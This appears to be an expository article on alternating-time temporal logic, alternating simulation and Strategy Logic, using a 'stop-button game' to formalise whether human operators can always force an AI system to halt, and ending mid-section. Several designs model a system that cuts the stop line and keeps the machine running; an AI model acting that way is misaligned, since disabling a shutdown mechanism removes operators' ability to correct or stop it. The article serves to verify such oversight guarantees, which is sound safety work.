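# Alternating-time temporal logic and alternating simulation: how to prove that an operator can always force a halt

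## Games, strategies and a stop-button example

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a participant or group of participants in a system can bring about, whatever the others do. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 1997) introduced it for verifying computer systems that interact with their surroundings. A year later, the same three researchers and Moshe Vardi defined alternating simulation, a relation between two models of a system. When the relation holds, whatever the group can force in the first model it can also force in the second, so an engineer can prove a claim on a small model and carry it over to a more detailed one.

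ATL can express the claim that human operators can always force an AI system to halt, because the claim is about what the operators have the power to do, whatever the AI system does. A proof of this claim covers every behaviour that the model allows, while even a long record of tests covers only what the system did when someone pressed the button. The proof's value therefore depends a good deal on how one builds the model.

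### Why a game

In *model checking*, a program decides whether a finite model of a system has a property written in a formal language. Before ATL, that language was usually a linear-time or branching-time logic. A formula of linear-time temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run of the system, and the system satisfies the formula if every run does. Branching-time logics, of which computation tree logic (CTL) is the standard example, let the engineer choose explicitly between "on all runs" and "on some run".

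Both kinds suit closed systems, whose own state completely determines their behaviour. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, journal version 2002) contrasts these with open systems, whose behaviour also depends on their environment. Open systems raise a third question, beyond whether all runs have a property and whether some run does. Can the system make its own choices so that the property holds whatever the environment chooses?

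That question combines "there is a choice for this component" with "for every choice of the rest". Having a winning strategy in a game means exactly this, but Laroussinie notes in a survey of temporal logics for games that the classical logics cannot easily express the combination. His example is a level crossing where one player runs the trains, another drives the cars, and a third, Alice, opens and closes the gate. If Alice can win, there is a gate controller that prevents crashes and never blocks anyone for ever.

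The word "game" implies less here than in economics. These models have no payoffs, though a modeller can add them, as Jamroga (2015) points out in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*. The opposing player need not have goals. It represents whatever the claim must hold against, such as a hostile program, an indifferent one or a loose cable.

### The stop-button game

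ATL formulas are true or false in the states of a *concurrent game structure*, a finite model in which every player picks a move at each step and the moves together fix the next state. In the definition that Alur and colleagues give, such a structure consists of:

- a number *k* of players;
- a finite set *Q* of states;
- a finite set of propositions, which are basic facts such as "halted";
- a labelling, which gives for each state the propositions that are true there;
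- for each player *a* and state *q*, a number *d*ₐ(*q*) ≥ 1 of available moves;
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and one move for each player and returns the next state.

Two details of the definition matter for safety claims. Every player always has at least one move, so every run is infinite. δ returns exactly one state, so nothing in the model happens by chance. If a line may fail by accident, the modeller must model the failure as a player's move.

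The stop-button game has two players, the operator (op) and the system (sys), and three states: run, cut and halted. In run, the system is working and the button is connected. The operator chooses *wait* or *press* and the system simultaneously chooses *work* or *cut*. Choosing *cut* disconnects the button. In the state cut, the operator can still wait or press, but neither has any effect, and the system alone determines whether the game stays in cut or returns to run. Once the game reaches halted, it stays there. The model has a single proposition, also called halted, which is true only in that state.

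Three designs differ in what happens when the operator presses the stop button just as the system cuts the line, and in whether a cut line leaves the machine running. In design A the press overrides a simultaneous cut, and in design B the cut overrides the press. Design C follows the fail-safe principle, so any cut leads to the halted state.

| Moves in run (op, sys) | Design A | Design B | Design C |
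|---|---|---|---|
| (wait, work) | run | run | run |
| (press, work) | halted | halted | halted |
| (wait, cut) | cut | cut | halted |
| (press, cut) | halted | cut | halted |

In design C, no play that starts in the state run reaches the state cut. In designs A and B, such a play can reach cut, and the operator then depends on the system to get back out of it.

### Strategies and outcomes

A *strategy* for a player is a rule that gives the player's next move for every history, which is the finite sequence of states up to the present one. A *coalition* is the set of players whose joint power a claim is about, and a joint strategy for it contains one strategy for each member. The *outcomes* of a joint strategy *F* from state *q*, written out(*q*, *F*), are the runs from *q* that are possible when coalition *A* follows *F*, over all the ways the other players might move.

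The operator's simplest strategy is to press at every step. From run in design A, this strategy has exactly one outcome: run, halted, halted and so on forever, because *work* and *cut* both lead to halted. In design B it has infinitely many outcomes. The system may work, in which case the next state is halted. It may instead cut and stay in cut forever, or cut, return to run, cut again and so on forever. No other strategy does better in design B, because *cut* prevents the halt whichever move the operator makes in run.

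Alur and colleagues also describe the meaning of an ability claim as a contest between a protagonist, who moves for the coalition, and an antagonist, who moves for everyone else. In each round the protagonist commits first and the antagonist replies. The operator's strategy therefore counts only if it works against every reply, not just when the operator correctly guesses what the system will do.

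Strategies in this definition may depend on the whole history of the game. In plain ATL this gives the operator no extra power, because a coalition that can reach its goal with such a strategy can also reach it with one that depends only on the current state. The definition also assumes that every player knows exactly which state the game is in, and this assumption does give the operator extra power.

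### The language of ATL

ATL builds its formulas from propositions with "not", "or" and the other logical connectives, together with the operator ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩, which means "coalition *A* has a joint strategy such that, whatever the others do, ...". What follows is a temporal goal:

- ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩X φ: in every outcome, φ is true in the next state.
- ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩G φ: in every outcome, φ is true in every state from the present one on.
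- ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ φ U ψ: in every outcome, ψ becomes true at some point, and φ is true in every state before that point.
- ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩F φ: in every outcome, φ is true now or at some later point. This is short for ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ true U φ.

The letters stand for next, always ("globally"), until and eventually ("in the future"). Under the third clause, state *q* satisfies ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ φ U ψ if there is a joint strategy *F* for *A* such that, for every run λ in out(*q*, *F*), there is a position *i* ≥ 0 where λ[*i*] satisfies ψ, and λ[*j*] satisfies φ for all 0 ≤ *j* < *i*. The order of the quantifiers is essential because it requires a single strategy to work for all of these runs.

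In the state run of design A, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X halted is true because one press is enough. In design B it is false, and so is the weaker ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, which sets no deadline. In design C, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩X halted is true again, and ⟨⟨sys⟩⟩X halted is also true because the system can stop itself by cutting the line. A formula's truth depends on the state. In design A, for example, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is true in run and false in cut, which matters for any claim that the operator can "always" force a halt.

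A coalition may be able to prevent an outcome without being able to bring about the one it wants. In an example from Jamroga, two robots move a carriage between three positions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Neither robot alone can determine the carriage's next position, but one of them can keep the carriage out of position 1 forever by waiting when it is in position 0 and pushing when it is in position 2. Together, the robots can move it to any position.

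If one side can't force a result, it doesn't follow that the other side can prevent it. In rock-paper-scissors, which Laroussinie sets up as a concurrent game structure, player 1 has no strategy for winning the next round, and player 2 has no strategy for stopping player 1 from winning it, because any move fixed in advance can be beaten. So when ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is false, we still have to check whether the system can block a halt. In design B it can, since ⟨⟨sys⟩⟩G ¬halted is true in run. The system's strategy is to cut and then stay in cut.

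ATL allows only one temporal operator directly after each ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩. A larger language, ATL\*, drops this restriction and can express goals such as ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩(F φ ∧ F ψ), which means "*A* has a single strategy that reaches φ and also reaches ψ". Memory starts to matter in ATL\*, because the coalition may need to make different moves on its first and second visits to the same state.

### What can happen and what the operator can force

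CTL writes A for "on all paths" and E for "on some path". (This A is unrelated to coalition *A* or design A.) The quantifiers A and E are both special cases of the coalition operator. The operator ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means "on all paths" because an empty coalition has no moves to choose, so its outcomes are all the runs from the given state. The operator ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩ means "on some path" because a coalition of all the players has no opponents, so each joint strategy leaves a single run. Since a strategy may depend on the history, the players can produce any run from the given state by agreeing, at each step, on moves that lead to the run's next state.

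ATL therefore contains CTL, and on a structure with only one player the two logics are the same. In all the richer versions of ATL that Jamroga considers, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ still means "on all paths", but ⟨⟨everyone⟩⟩ no longer matches "on some path" once players have incomplete information about the state.

An engineer who works in CTL and wants to certify the stop button would probably write AG EF halted, which says that from every reachable state, some path leads to halted. This is true in design B. From run, the moves (press, work) lead to halted. From cut, the system can return to run, where the same moves lead to halted. In ATL the formula becomes ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨op, sys⟩⟩F halted, which guarantees only that the operator and the system can halt the machine together. The operator cannot force a halt alone, since ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is false in run.

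No CTL formula can distinguish design A from design B. In both designs, run leads to run, cut or halted, cut leads to cut or run, and halted leads to itself. Their graphs of possible steps are therefore identical, and CTL takes only that graph into account. The designs differ only in whose choice brings about which step. The operator can force a halt from run in one design but not in the other, and someone who checks only CTL properties cannot tell which.

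Alur and colleagues make the same point with a process that sets a variable *x* and an environment that sets a variable *y*. In one version, the environment chooses *y* at each step independently of the new value of *x*, while in the other its choice may depend on that value. Both versions allow the same runs, but the environment has a strategy to keep *x* and *y* always equal only in the second version.

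Alur and colleagues take a practical example from hardware, the Gigamax cache-coherence protocol, which governs how several processors share memory. Kenneth McMillan had verified it with his CTL model checker SMV. One requirement was that no processor should ever be permanently blocked from a memory cell. For a processor *a*, the CTL version was AG(EF read ∧ EF write). This guarantees only that all the processors could at any point cooperate so that *a* eventually reads and writes, which Alur and colleagues call "collaborative possibility". They propose AG(⟨⟨*a*⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨*a*⟩⟩F write) instead, under which *a* gets its access no matter what the other processors do, and call this "adversarial possibility". The informal requirement was the adversarial one. Writing the weaker formula is an easy mistake, and a passed check does not reveal it.

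The adversarial version also has an advantage when components are combined. If ⟨⟨*a*⟩⟩F φ holds for component *a* on its own, as an open system, it still holds in the assembled system, as Alur and colleagues observe, because *a* can force φ whatever its surroundings do. EF φ may hold for a component on its own but fail once other components join it, because reaching φ may have depended on behaviour that those components never produce.

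Assuming more about the other player can also make a failed claim true. Alur and colleagues describe a train that asks a controller for permission to enter a gate. The train cannot force its way in, because the controller may refuse for ever. Under a strong fairness constraint, a controller that faces the request infinitely often must also grant it infinitely often, so the train can get in by continuing to ask. A similar assumption works for Design B. If the system does not stay in cut for ever, and does not choose *cut* on every one of infinitely many visits to run, an operator who keeps pressing will eventually succeed. But this assumption rules out the very behaviour that the button is there to guard against, so the proof is only as reliable as the evidence for the assumption.

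### Where the logic came from

Alur and colleagues did not invent the idea of reading specifications as games. They list four earlier problems in which other researchers had kept the syntax of LTL or CTL and given it a new, game-like meaning:

- *Receptiveness* asks whether a system can extend every safe finite run to an infinite run that also meets its liveness requirements, irrespective of the environment.
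- *Realizability* asks for a system that answers every possible sequence of inputs with outputs that satisfy a given LTL formula.
- *Supervisory control* starts from a machine with controllable and uncontrollable transitions, and asks for a controller that keeps it within a set of safe states.
- *Module checking* asks whether a branching-time formula stays true however the environment restricts its own choices.

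ATL and ATL\* instead express the game in the formula itself. Supervisory control becomes the model-checking question of whether ⟨⟨control⟩⟩G safe is true, and receptiveness and realizability become questions about ATL\* formulas. The stop-button problem is similar to supervisory control. The operator is the controller, but the goal is to reach a halted state rather than to stay within a set of safe states.

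ATL does not cover module checking, as Jamroga and Murano (2014) proved in *On Module Checking and Strategies*, although many researchers had believed that it did. Complexity results had already hinted at this. Checking an ATL formula on a model is P-complete, whereas module checking for CTL is complete for the much harder class EXPTIME, which would be odd if module checking were merely a special case of ATL. The proof uses two small models that satisfy exactly the same ATL\* formulas but give different answers in module checking. In module checking, the environment's restriction stays in force while one evaluates the rest of the formula, whereas in ATL every nested ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ starts afresh, with all moves available again. The 2002 paper had already described ATL and module checking as incomparable fragments of a larger "game logic".

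The models also changed between the conference paper and the journal paper. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, recount that the first version used alternating transition systems, in which each player's move is a set of states the player would like the game to go to next. The chosen sets must always have exactly one state in common, which becomes the next state. These models are awkward to design by hand. In 2002, concurrent game structures replaced them, using a plain table of moves and results. Laroussinie and colleagues showed how to translate each kind of model into the other.

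Jamroga traces the wish for a logic of ability further back, to a 1969 paper in which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted a program that would decide what to do by inferring that a certain strategy achieves a certain goal. Marc Pauly developed coalition logic independently of ATL, and it corresponds to the part of ATL whose only temporal operator is X.

The logic has remained in steady use. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) contrasts temporal logics, which express how a system evolves, with ATL\*, which expresses who can direct its evolution. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes ATL\* as still the dominant specification language of multi-agent verification tools, but reports no known work that applies such verification to language-model agents to check that they keep to a negotiation protocol. For speed and scale,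 the paper's own software checks individual messages while the agents run and does not prove anything about the full state space.

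## Writing down the claim that operators can always force a halt

The requirement "human operators can always force a halt" is ambiguous, mostly because of the word "always". Several ATL formulas fit it, and some are true in the stop-button game while others are false.

### What "always" covers

The weakest candidate is ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, which means that from the present state the operator has a strategy that leads to a halt whatever the system does. This is true in the state run of design A, because a press leads to halted whether the system works or cuts. But the formula covers only strategies that begin now, so an operator who waits one step may no longer have one.

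Putting ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G in front extends the claim to later moments and gives the *halt claim*, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted. Since ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means "on all runs", the operator must be able to force a halt from every state reachable by any combination of moves. The halt claim is false in design A because, if the operator waits while the system cuts, the game moves to the cut state, and the system can keep it there forever.

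Alur and colleagues use the same pattern for a railway gate. Their formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(in gate → ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩X out of gate) means that the controller can always clear an occupied gate within one step. They point out that neither CTL nor CTL\*, which extends CTL by allowing temporal operators to be combined freely, can express such requirements.

A weaker claim is that the operator has some strategy under which the power to halt never lapses, written ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted. One might prefer it because the halt claim also counts runs on which the operator was careless. The weaker claim is true in the state run of design A, but the only strategy that works is to press at once. The game then stays in halted, where "now or later halted" is trivially true. Any strategy that waits even once in run gives the system a chance to cut.

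To exclude this case, we can require that the machine keeps running: ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G(¬halted ∧ ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted). This is false in design A, since pressing stops the machine and waiting puts the button at risk. It becomes true if we add a third operator move, *inspect*, which blocks a simultaneous cut and leaves the machine running. An operator who inspects at every step stays in run forever and can still press at any time. The halt claim remains false, because an operator who waits instead can still lose the line. The logic cannot settle whether a power that depends on constant vigilance is good enough, because that is a question about staffing.

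In design C, the halt claim is true if the machine starts in run. Every pair of moves from run leads to run or halted. In run, a press halts the machine whatever the system does, and in halted the machine has already halted. The state cut would still fail the test, but no play from run reaches it. Because the claim holds for a given starting state, a certificate has to name that state.

| Formula, in the state run | Design A | Design B | Design C |
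|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted | true | false | true |
| ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted | true | false | true |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted (the halt claim) | false | false | true |
| ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G(¬halted ∧ ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted) | false | false | false |

The last formula is false even in design C. The fail-safe line lets the system stop itself, so no operator strategy can guarantee that the machine keeps running.

### A machine that also runs

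A machine that nobody can switch on satisfies the halt claim, so we also need to require that the machine can run without being halted. We again have to decide who must have the power to ensure this.

The power to keep the machine running should belong to the operator and the system together, which we write as ⟨⟨op, sys⟩⟩G ¬halted. With both players in the coalition, the formula means only that some run avoids halted, a weak requirement that still excludes a machine that never starts. Design C satisfies it, since the operator can wait and the system can work forever. The system cannot have this power alone, because if ⟨⟨sys⟩⟩G ¬halted were true, the system could keep the machine running whatever the operator did, which contradicts ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted. If both players followed their strategies, the resulting run would have to reach halted and also avoid it. The operator should have this power alone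 only if we want to forbid the system to shut itself down.

### Who counts as an operator

A control room usually has more than one person in it. With two operators, op1 and op2, at least four claims could follow the ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G:

- ⟨⟨op1⟩⟩F halted: one named operator can force a halt.
- ⟨⟨op1⟩⟩F halted ∧ ⟨⟨op2⟩⟩F halted: either operator can do it without the other.
- ⟨⟨op1⟩⟩F halted ∨ ⟨⟨op2⟩⟩F halted: at every moment at least one of them can, though it need not always be the same one.
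- ⟨⟨op1, op2⟩⟩F halted: the two can do it together.

Everyone outside the coalition counts as an opponent, so ⟨⟨op1⟩⟩F halted requires op1 to succeed even if op2 is holding down a "resume" key. Adding people to the coalition weakens the claim, and the joint version follows from each of the other three. If an operator may be absent, bribed or deceived, the requirement to aim for is that either operator can force a halt alone.

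Some designs deliberately require two operators to act together, because an unnecessary halt is dangerous too. Laroussinie gives a pattern that fits: ¬⟨⟨op1⟩⟩F halted ∧ ¬⟨⟨op2⟩⟩F halted ∧ ⟨⟨op1, op2⟩⟩F halted. This says that neither operator can force a halt alone, but both can together. The drawback is that one operator's refusal may be enough to prevent a halt.

Equipment raises the same question. If the network that carries the stop signal is a player, leaving it out of the coalition treats it as hostile, and few designs would then satisfy the claim. Broersen objects in *CTL.STIT* that ATL describes ability "of a very idealized kind". In ATL's sense, nobody can open a door, because someone on the other side might be holding it shut, whereas in ordinary talk about abilities we assume that others behave normally.

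Including the network in the coalition assumes too much, since the network would then choose its moves to help the operator. An engineer usually means "if the network is keeping the line up, the operator can force a halt". ATL cannot express that condition, as Broersen notes of a similar example, because it describes what a player is doing, and ATL covers only what players can do. The logic CTL.STIT adds a logical operator for this ("stit" abbreviates "seeing to it that"). An engineer can instead build the network's assumed behaviour into the model, which the ATL model checker Mocha supports. The formula then doesn't show the assumption, so someone has to record it elsewhere.

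### Richer goals

In ATL\*, any LTL formula may follow ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩, and its basic parts may themselves be ability claims. A machine that idles for ever never halts, so the companion requirement must be strengthened if we also want useful work, and ATL cannot express the stronger version. If the proposition "done" is true whenever the machine finishes a task, the ATL\* formula ⟨⟨op, sys⟩⟩(G ¬halted ∧ G F done) requires a run that never halts and finishes tasks infinitely often.

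"Halt" can also mean "halt for good". Suppose the system can restart a machine once after the first halt, but a second press stops it permanently. An operator who presses whenever the machine is running ensures that it eventually stays halted, whether or not the system uses its restart. So the ATL\* formula ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F G halted is true. The nearest ATL formula, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F⟨⟨op⟩⟩G halted, is false. It requires the game to reach a state from which the operator can prevent any restart, and the game never reaches one if the system leaves its restart unused.

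ATL\* can also describe what the operator of a bad design can still guarantee. In design B, suppose a proposition "cut" is true in the state cut. An operator who presses at every step forces F halted ∨ G F cut, which means that the machine halts or the game is in the state cut infinitely often. The operator cannot force either half alone. As Laroussinie warns, a coalition that can force "one or the other" may be unable to force either, so one cannot move an "or" outside ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩. The guarantee is weak, but a monitor that watches the line could use it.

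Alur and colleagues observe that ATL\* formulas can also express fairness assumptions if the model has suitable propositions. Design B needed the assumption that the system does not obstruct the operator forever. The claim can then include this assumption, as ⟨⟨op⟩⟩(fair → F halted), so anyone who reads the certificate will see it.

### What happens to the first strategy

In ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, for the outer ⟨⟨op⟩⟩, the operator picks a strategy, which determines which states the game can visit. At each of those states, the inner ⟨⟨op⟩⟩ lets the operator switch to any other strategy. *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, by Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, compares this with the formula ∃x(x = 1 ∧ ∃x x = 0), which is true because the second ∃x allows a new value for x.

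One example is an agent that needs a shared resource. While the agent waits, it can take control of the resource at any step, but it keeps control for only one step and can never regain it. Let p mean that the agent has control. Then ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is true, because the agent can wait for ever and remain able to take the resource at every step. If it ever takes the resource, it loses that ability.

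Ågotnes and colleagues therefore propose a variant in which strategies are *irrevocable*. When a coalition *A* picks a strategy, we delete all its other moves from the model and evaluate the rest of the formula in what remains. *A* then has no choices left at a nested ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩, so the operator works like ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩. Under this reading ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is false.

For a stop button, the ordinary reading is usually the right one, because the operator should be able to keep the system running while retaining the power to halt it. Under irrevocable strategies, the formula for this, ⟨⟨op⟩⟩G(¬halted ∧ ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted), is false in every model, because the same strategy would have to both prevent a halt and guarantee one. The halt claim has the same truth value under both readings, since its outer coalition is empty and has no strategy to discard.

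Irrevocable strategies suit things that somebody installs and leaves running. Suppose design A also has a watchdog program that can repair a cut line, which returns the game to run. We want to say that the watchdog has a strategy under which the operator can always force a halt. In ATL, ⟨⟨watchdog⟩⟩G⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted is false, because the watchdog counts as an opponent in the inner claim and can stop repairing just when the operator needs it. With irrevocable strategies the formula is true, because the watchdog keeps running its repair program.

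Laroussinie describes a similar problem in which a server should have one strategy that lets each client, on its own, get its requests granted. Every attempt to write this in ATL fails because the server drops its strategy, the server uses a different strategy for each client, or the clients have to cooperate. His solution, *strategy contexts*, keeps each player's strategy in force until a later operator in the formula gives that player a new one.

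Under irrevocable strategies, memory matters, as it does in ATL\*, because a strategy such as "wait now, press next time" needs two different moves in the same state. The more serious problem for certification concerns alternating bisimulation. If this relation holds between two models, they satisfy the same ATL formulas, but the guarantee does not extend to irrevocable strategies or strategy contexts. An engineer who plans to prove the claim on a simplified model therefore has a practical reason to stay within ATL.

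### Strategies with names

*Strategy Logic* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, 2007) went further and let formulas refer to strategies by name, in order to express Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Its logic covered two players who take turns. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2011) extended it to any number of players who move simultaneously. A formula in the extended logic first picks a strategy, with ∃x ("there is a strategy x") or ∀x ("for every strategy x"), and then assigns it to a player. For example, (op, x) means "the operator follows x".

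In this notation ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted becomes

∃x ∀y (op, x)(sys, y) F halted.

One operator strategy x has to work against every policy y of the system ("policy" is the usual word for a strategy in machine learning). But a real system runs only the policy its developer deployed, so we might require only that the operator has a response to that policy.

If the deployed policy is known and simple enough to model, checking whether the operator can halt it needs no new logic. We fix the system's moves in the model and check whether some run reaches halted. If the policy is unknown, we can swap the quantifiers to get ∀y ∃x (op, x)(sys, y) F halted, which means that every policy has a response that leads to a halt, though different policies may need different responses. With only two players, ATL can also express this as ⟦sys⟧F halted, short for ¬⟨⟨sys⟩⟩G ¬halted. Alur and colleagues read ⟦A⟧ as "*A*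 cannot avoid". The order of the quantifiers makes no difference in turn-based games or in designs A, B and C, but it can in other games with simultaneous moves.

Strategy Logic becomes necessary when a single policy has to meet two conditions. Suppose a developer wants to deploy a policy under which the machine keeps running if the operator leaves it alone and halts if the operator intervenes:

∃y (∃w (op, w)(sys, y) G ¬halted ∧ ∃x (op, x)(sys, y) F halted).

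The same y appears in both halves. Chatterjee and colleagues give a formula of this shape as one that ATL\* cannot express.

Two small machines show why. On the first, the system chooses *continue* or *stop* at each step, and the operator's button does nothing. The second adds a third option for the system, *listen*, which halts the machine if the operator presses the button and leaves it running if the operator waits. The formula is false on the first machine, since under any fixed policy the operator's behaviour changes nothing. It is true on the second, since the policy of always listening satisfies both halves. Yet no ATL\* formula distinguishes the two machines. On both, the system can force either result, alone or together with the operator, and the operator alone can force neither. ATL\* expresses only what coalitions can force, so it cannot detect the *listen* option, which gives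 no coalition any new power.

Design B shows that a design can allow a good policy without being a good design. The policy formula is true in design B because, if the system always works, the machine runs for as long as the operator waits and halts at the first press. The halt claim is still false, because other policies cut the line. An operator of design B may therefore have a stop button that works until somebody retrains or replaces the policy. The policy formula also shows only that a suitable policy exists, so the developer would still need evidence that the deployed policy is suitable.

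Between "this policy" and "every policy" lies another option, which Chatterjee and colleagues also write down: a strategy that succeeds against any opponent whose own strategy ensures a given property. For the operator this is

∃x ∀y ((∀w (op, w)(sys, y) G ¬cut) → (op, x)(sys, y) F halted).

The claim means that a single operator strategy halts every policy that never cuts the line, whatever the operator does. This is true in design B, where the strategy is to press. The claim is then only as strong as the evidence that the deployed policy never cuts the line.

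Named strategies also let us require members of a coalition to share a strategy. In ∃x ∀z (op1, x)(op2, x)(sys, z) F halted, both operators follow x, as they would if they worked from one manual. Mogavero and colleagues make two agents share a strategy in the same way.

However, a "response" in Strategy Logic may be one that no operator could carry out. A strategy that comes after ∀y may depend on the whole of y, including what the system would do later or in situations that never arise. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2026), in *A Look Back at Strategy Logic*, point out that a player's current choice may then depend on an opponent's future choice.

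### What the extra expressiveness costs

Alur and colleagues showed that checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula. For ATL\*, they proved the problem complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an input of size *n*. The doubly exponential growth comes from the length of the formula, and for formulas of bounded length the time is polynomial in the size of the model.

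Model checking for the full Strategy Logic of Mogavero and colleagues is *nonelementary*, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time it takes. The height of the tower depends on how often the formula switches between ∃ and ∀, because eliminating a quantifier can make the algorithm's automaton exponentially larger. Here too the time is polynomial in the size of the model, so checking a short formula on a large model may still be feasible.

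Mogavero and colleagues also identified a fragment of Strategy Logic that is easier to check, *One-Goal Strategy Logic*. Each temporal goal must have its own block of quantifiers and its own assignment of strategies to all the players. The fragment is strictly more expressive than ATL\*, but checking it is 2EXPTIME-complete, no harder than ATL\*. This is because a response needs to depend only on what the other strategies do on the history that has actually occurred, so the algorithm can reason about one move at a time. The group had earlier published a 2EXPTIME algorithm for all of Strategy Logic, but it turned out to work only for this fragment.

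| Language | Cost of checking a formula on a model |
|---|---|
| ATL | proportional to model size × formula length |
| ATL with irrevocable, memoryless strategies | NP-hard; polynomial time with the help of a solver for NP problems |
| ATL\* | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| One-Goal Strategy Logic | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Full Strategy Logic | nonelementary |

In a correction to their paper, Ågotnes and colleagues limit the result for irrevocable strategies to formulas in which every "not" stands directly before a proposition.

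The formula ∀y ∃x (op, x)(sys, y) F halted belongs to the one-goal fragment. The formula about a single policy with two goals is outside that fragment, but it never switches between ∃ and ∀. For games in which players take turns, Chatterjee and colleagues place formulas with at most one switch at the same level of complexity as ATL\*.

Before designing anything, an engineer may also want to know whether a list of requirements is consistent, meaning that some model satisfies it. No algorithm can decide this for full Strategy Logic. For the one-goal fragment, *Reasoning about Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2016) gives a procedure that takes doubly exponential time. We already know that the halt claim and its companion ⟨⟨op, sys⟩⟩G ¬halted are consistent, because design C satisfies both. Both are also plain ATL, so certifying them does not require any of the more computationally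 demanding languages.

### A power to halt and a working button

The halt claim means that in every reachable state some strategy leads to a halt. It does not identify the strategy, which may be to press the button, to pull the plug or to enter a long series of commands, and may differ from one state to the next. Whether the operator knows which strategy works is a separate matter. A manager who reads "operators can always force a halt" will probably think of the red button, and that the button works is a different claim:

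⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(pressed → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F halted).

The property "on every run, a press leads to a halt" does not involve strategies, so an engineer can check it with an ordinary CTL or LTL model checker. The model only needs a proposition "pressed", which is true in a state if the operator's last move was a press. Because propositions describe states, not moves, the modeller has to split each state according to the move that led to it.

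The button claim is true in design C but false in design A, where a press in the state cut has no effect. Neither the button claim nor the halt claim implies the other. If we disconnect the button in design C but let the operator pull the plug, the halt claim is true and the button claim is false. If instead the system can lock a cover over a working button, the button claim is true because every press that occurs halts the machine, but the halt claim is false because the system can prevent the operator from pressing the button.

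In the second case, the button claim needs to be paired with ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨op⟩⟩X pressed, which means that the operator can press the button at every moment. Together the two claims imply the halt claim, because the operator can press the button from any reachable state and every run from there reaches halted. Where a design has one official way to stop the machine, proving both claims is better than proving the halt claim alone, since it certifies the procedure that the operators will practise.

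## Checking the claim on a finite model

A model checker decides whether an ATL formula is true in a given state by computing the set of all states where the formula is true and checking whether the given state is in it. It starts with the innermost part of the formula and works outwards. For the halt claim, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, it finds the states where halted is true, then the states where the operator can force a halt, and finally the states from which every play stays within that second set.

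### The algorithm

Only one operation in the model-checking algorithm involves the players' moves, and Alur and colleagues call it *Pre*. Given a coalition *A* and a target set of states ρ, Pre(*A*, ρ) contains every state from which *A* has a joint move that puts the next state in ρ, whatever moves the other players make.

Pre(op, {halted}) is {run, halted} in design A, where a press overrides a simultaneous cut, and only {halted} in design B, where it doesn't. For the empty coalition, Pre(∅, ρ) contains the states whose successors are all in ρ.

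To evaluate ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩F φ, the checker grows a set:

1. Start with the states where φ is true.
2. Add every state in Pre(*A*, current set).
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

To evaluate ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩G φ, it shrinks one:

1. Start with all the states.
2. Keep only those that satisfy φ and belong to Pre(*A*, current set).
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

The procedure for ⟨⟨*A*⟩⟩ φ U ψ is the same as the one for F, except that it starts from the states where ψ is true and adds a state only if φ is true there. Both loops must end, because the model has finitely many states and every round except the last adds or removes at least one.

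The set that the F loop returns for the operator satisfies *Z* = {halted} ∪ Pre(op, *Z*), but so do other sets, which is why the loop's starting point matters. The set of all states is a solution in every design, even B, since every move leads to some state. The correct answer is the smallest solution. The checker grows the set from the target so that each state it adds is a finite number of forced steps from a halt. For G the correct answer is the largest solution, because a play that stays safe for ever never has to reach a target. Jamroga and Penczek's *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* gives the matching equations for CTL, which replace Pre with "on some path, next" or "on all paths, next". A programmer can therefore turn a CTL checker into an ATL checker by changing that one operation.

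### The three designs by hand

For ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F halted, the computation goes as follows.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | {halted} | {run, halted} | no change |
| Design B | {halted} | no change | |
| Design C | {halted} | {run, halted} | no change |

The state cut never joins the set, because the system can keep the game there. Designs A and C therefore give the same answer.

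Designs A and C give different results for the outer ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G. In the first round, the checker keeps the states where the operator can force a halt, which are run and halted in both designs. In the next round, it keeps only those whose successors are all in this set. In design A, the moves (wait, cut) lead from run to the state cut, so the checker removes run. Only halted remains, and the set then stops changing. In design C, run leads only to run and halted, so the checker removes nothing. This confirms that the halt claim is true at run in design C and false at run in design A.

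### Reading off the strategy

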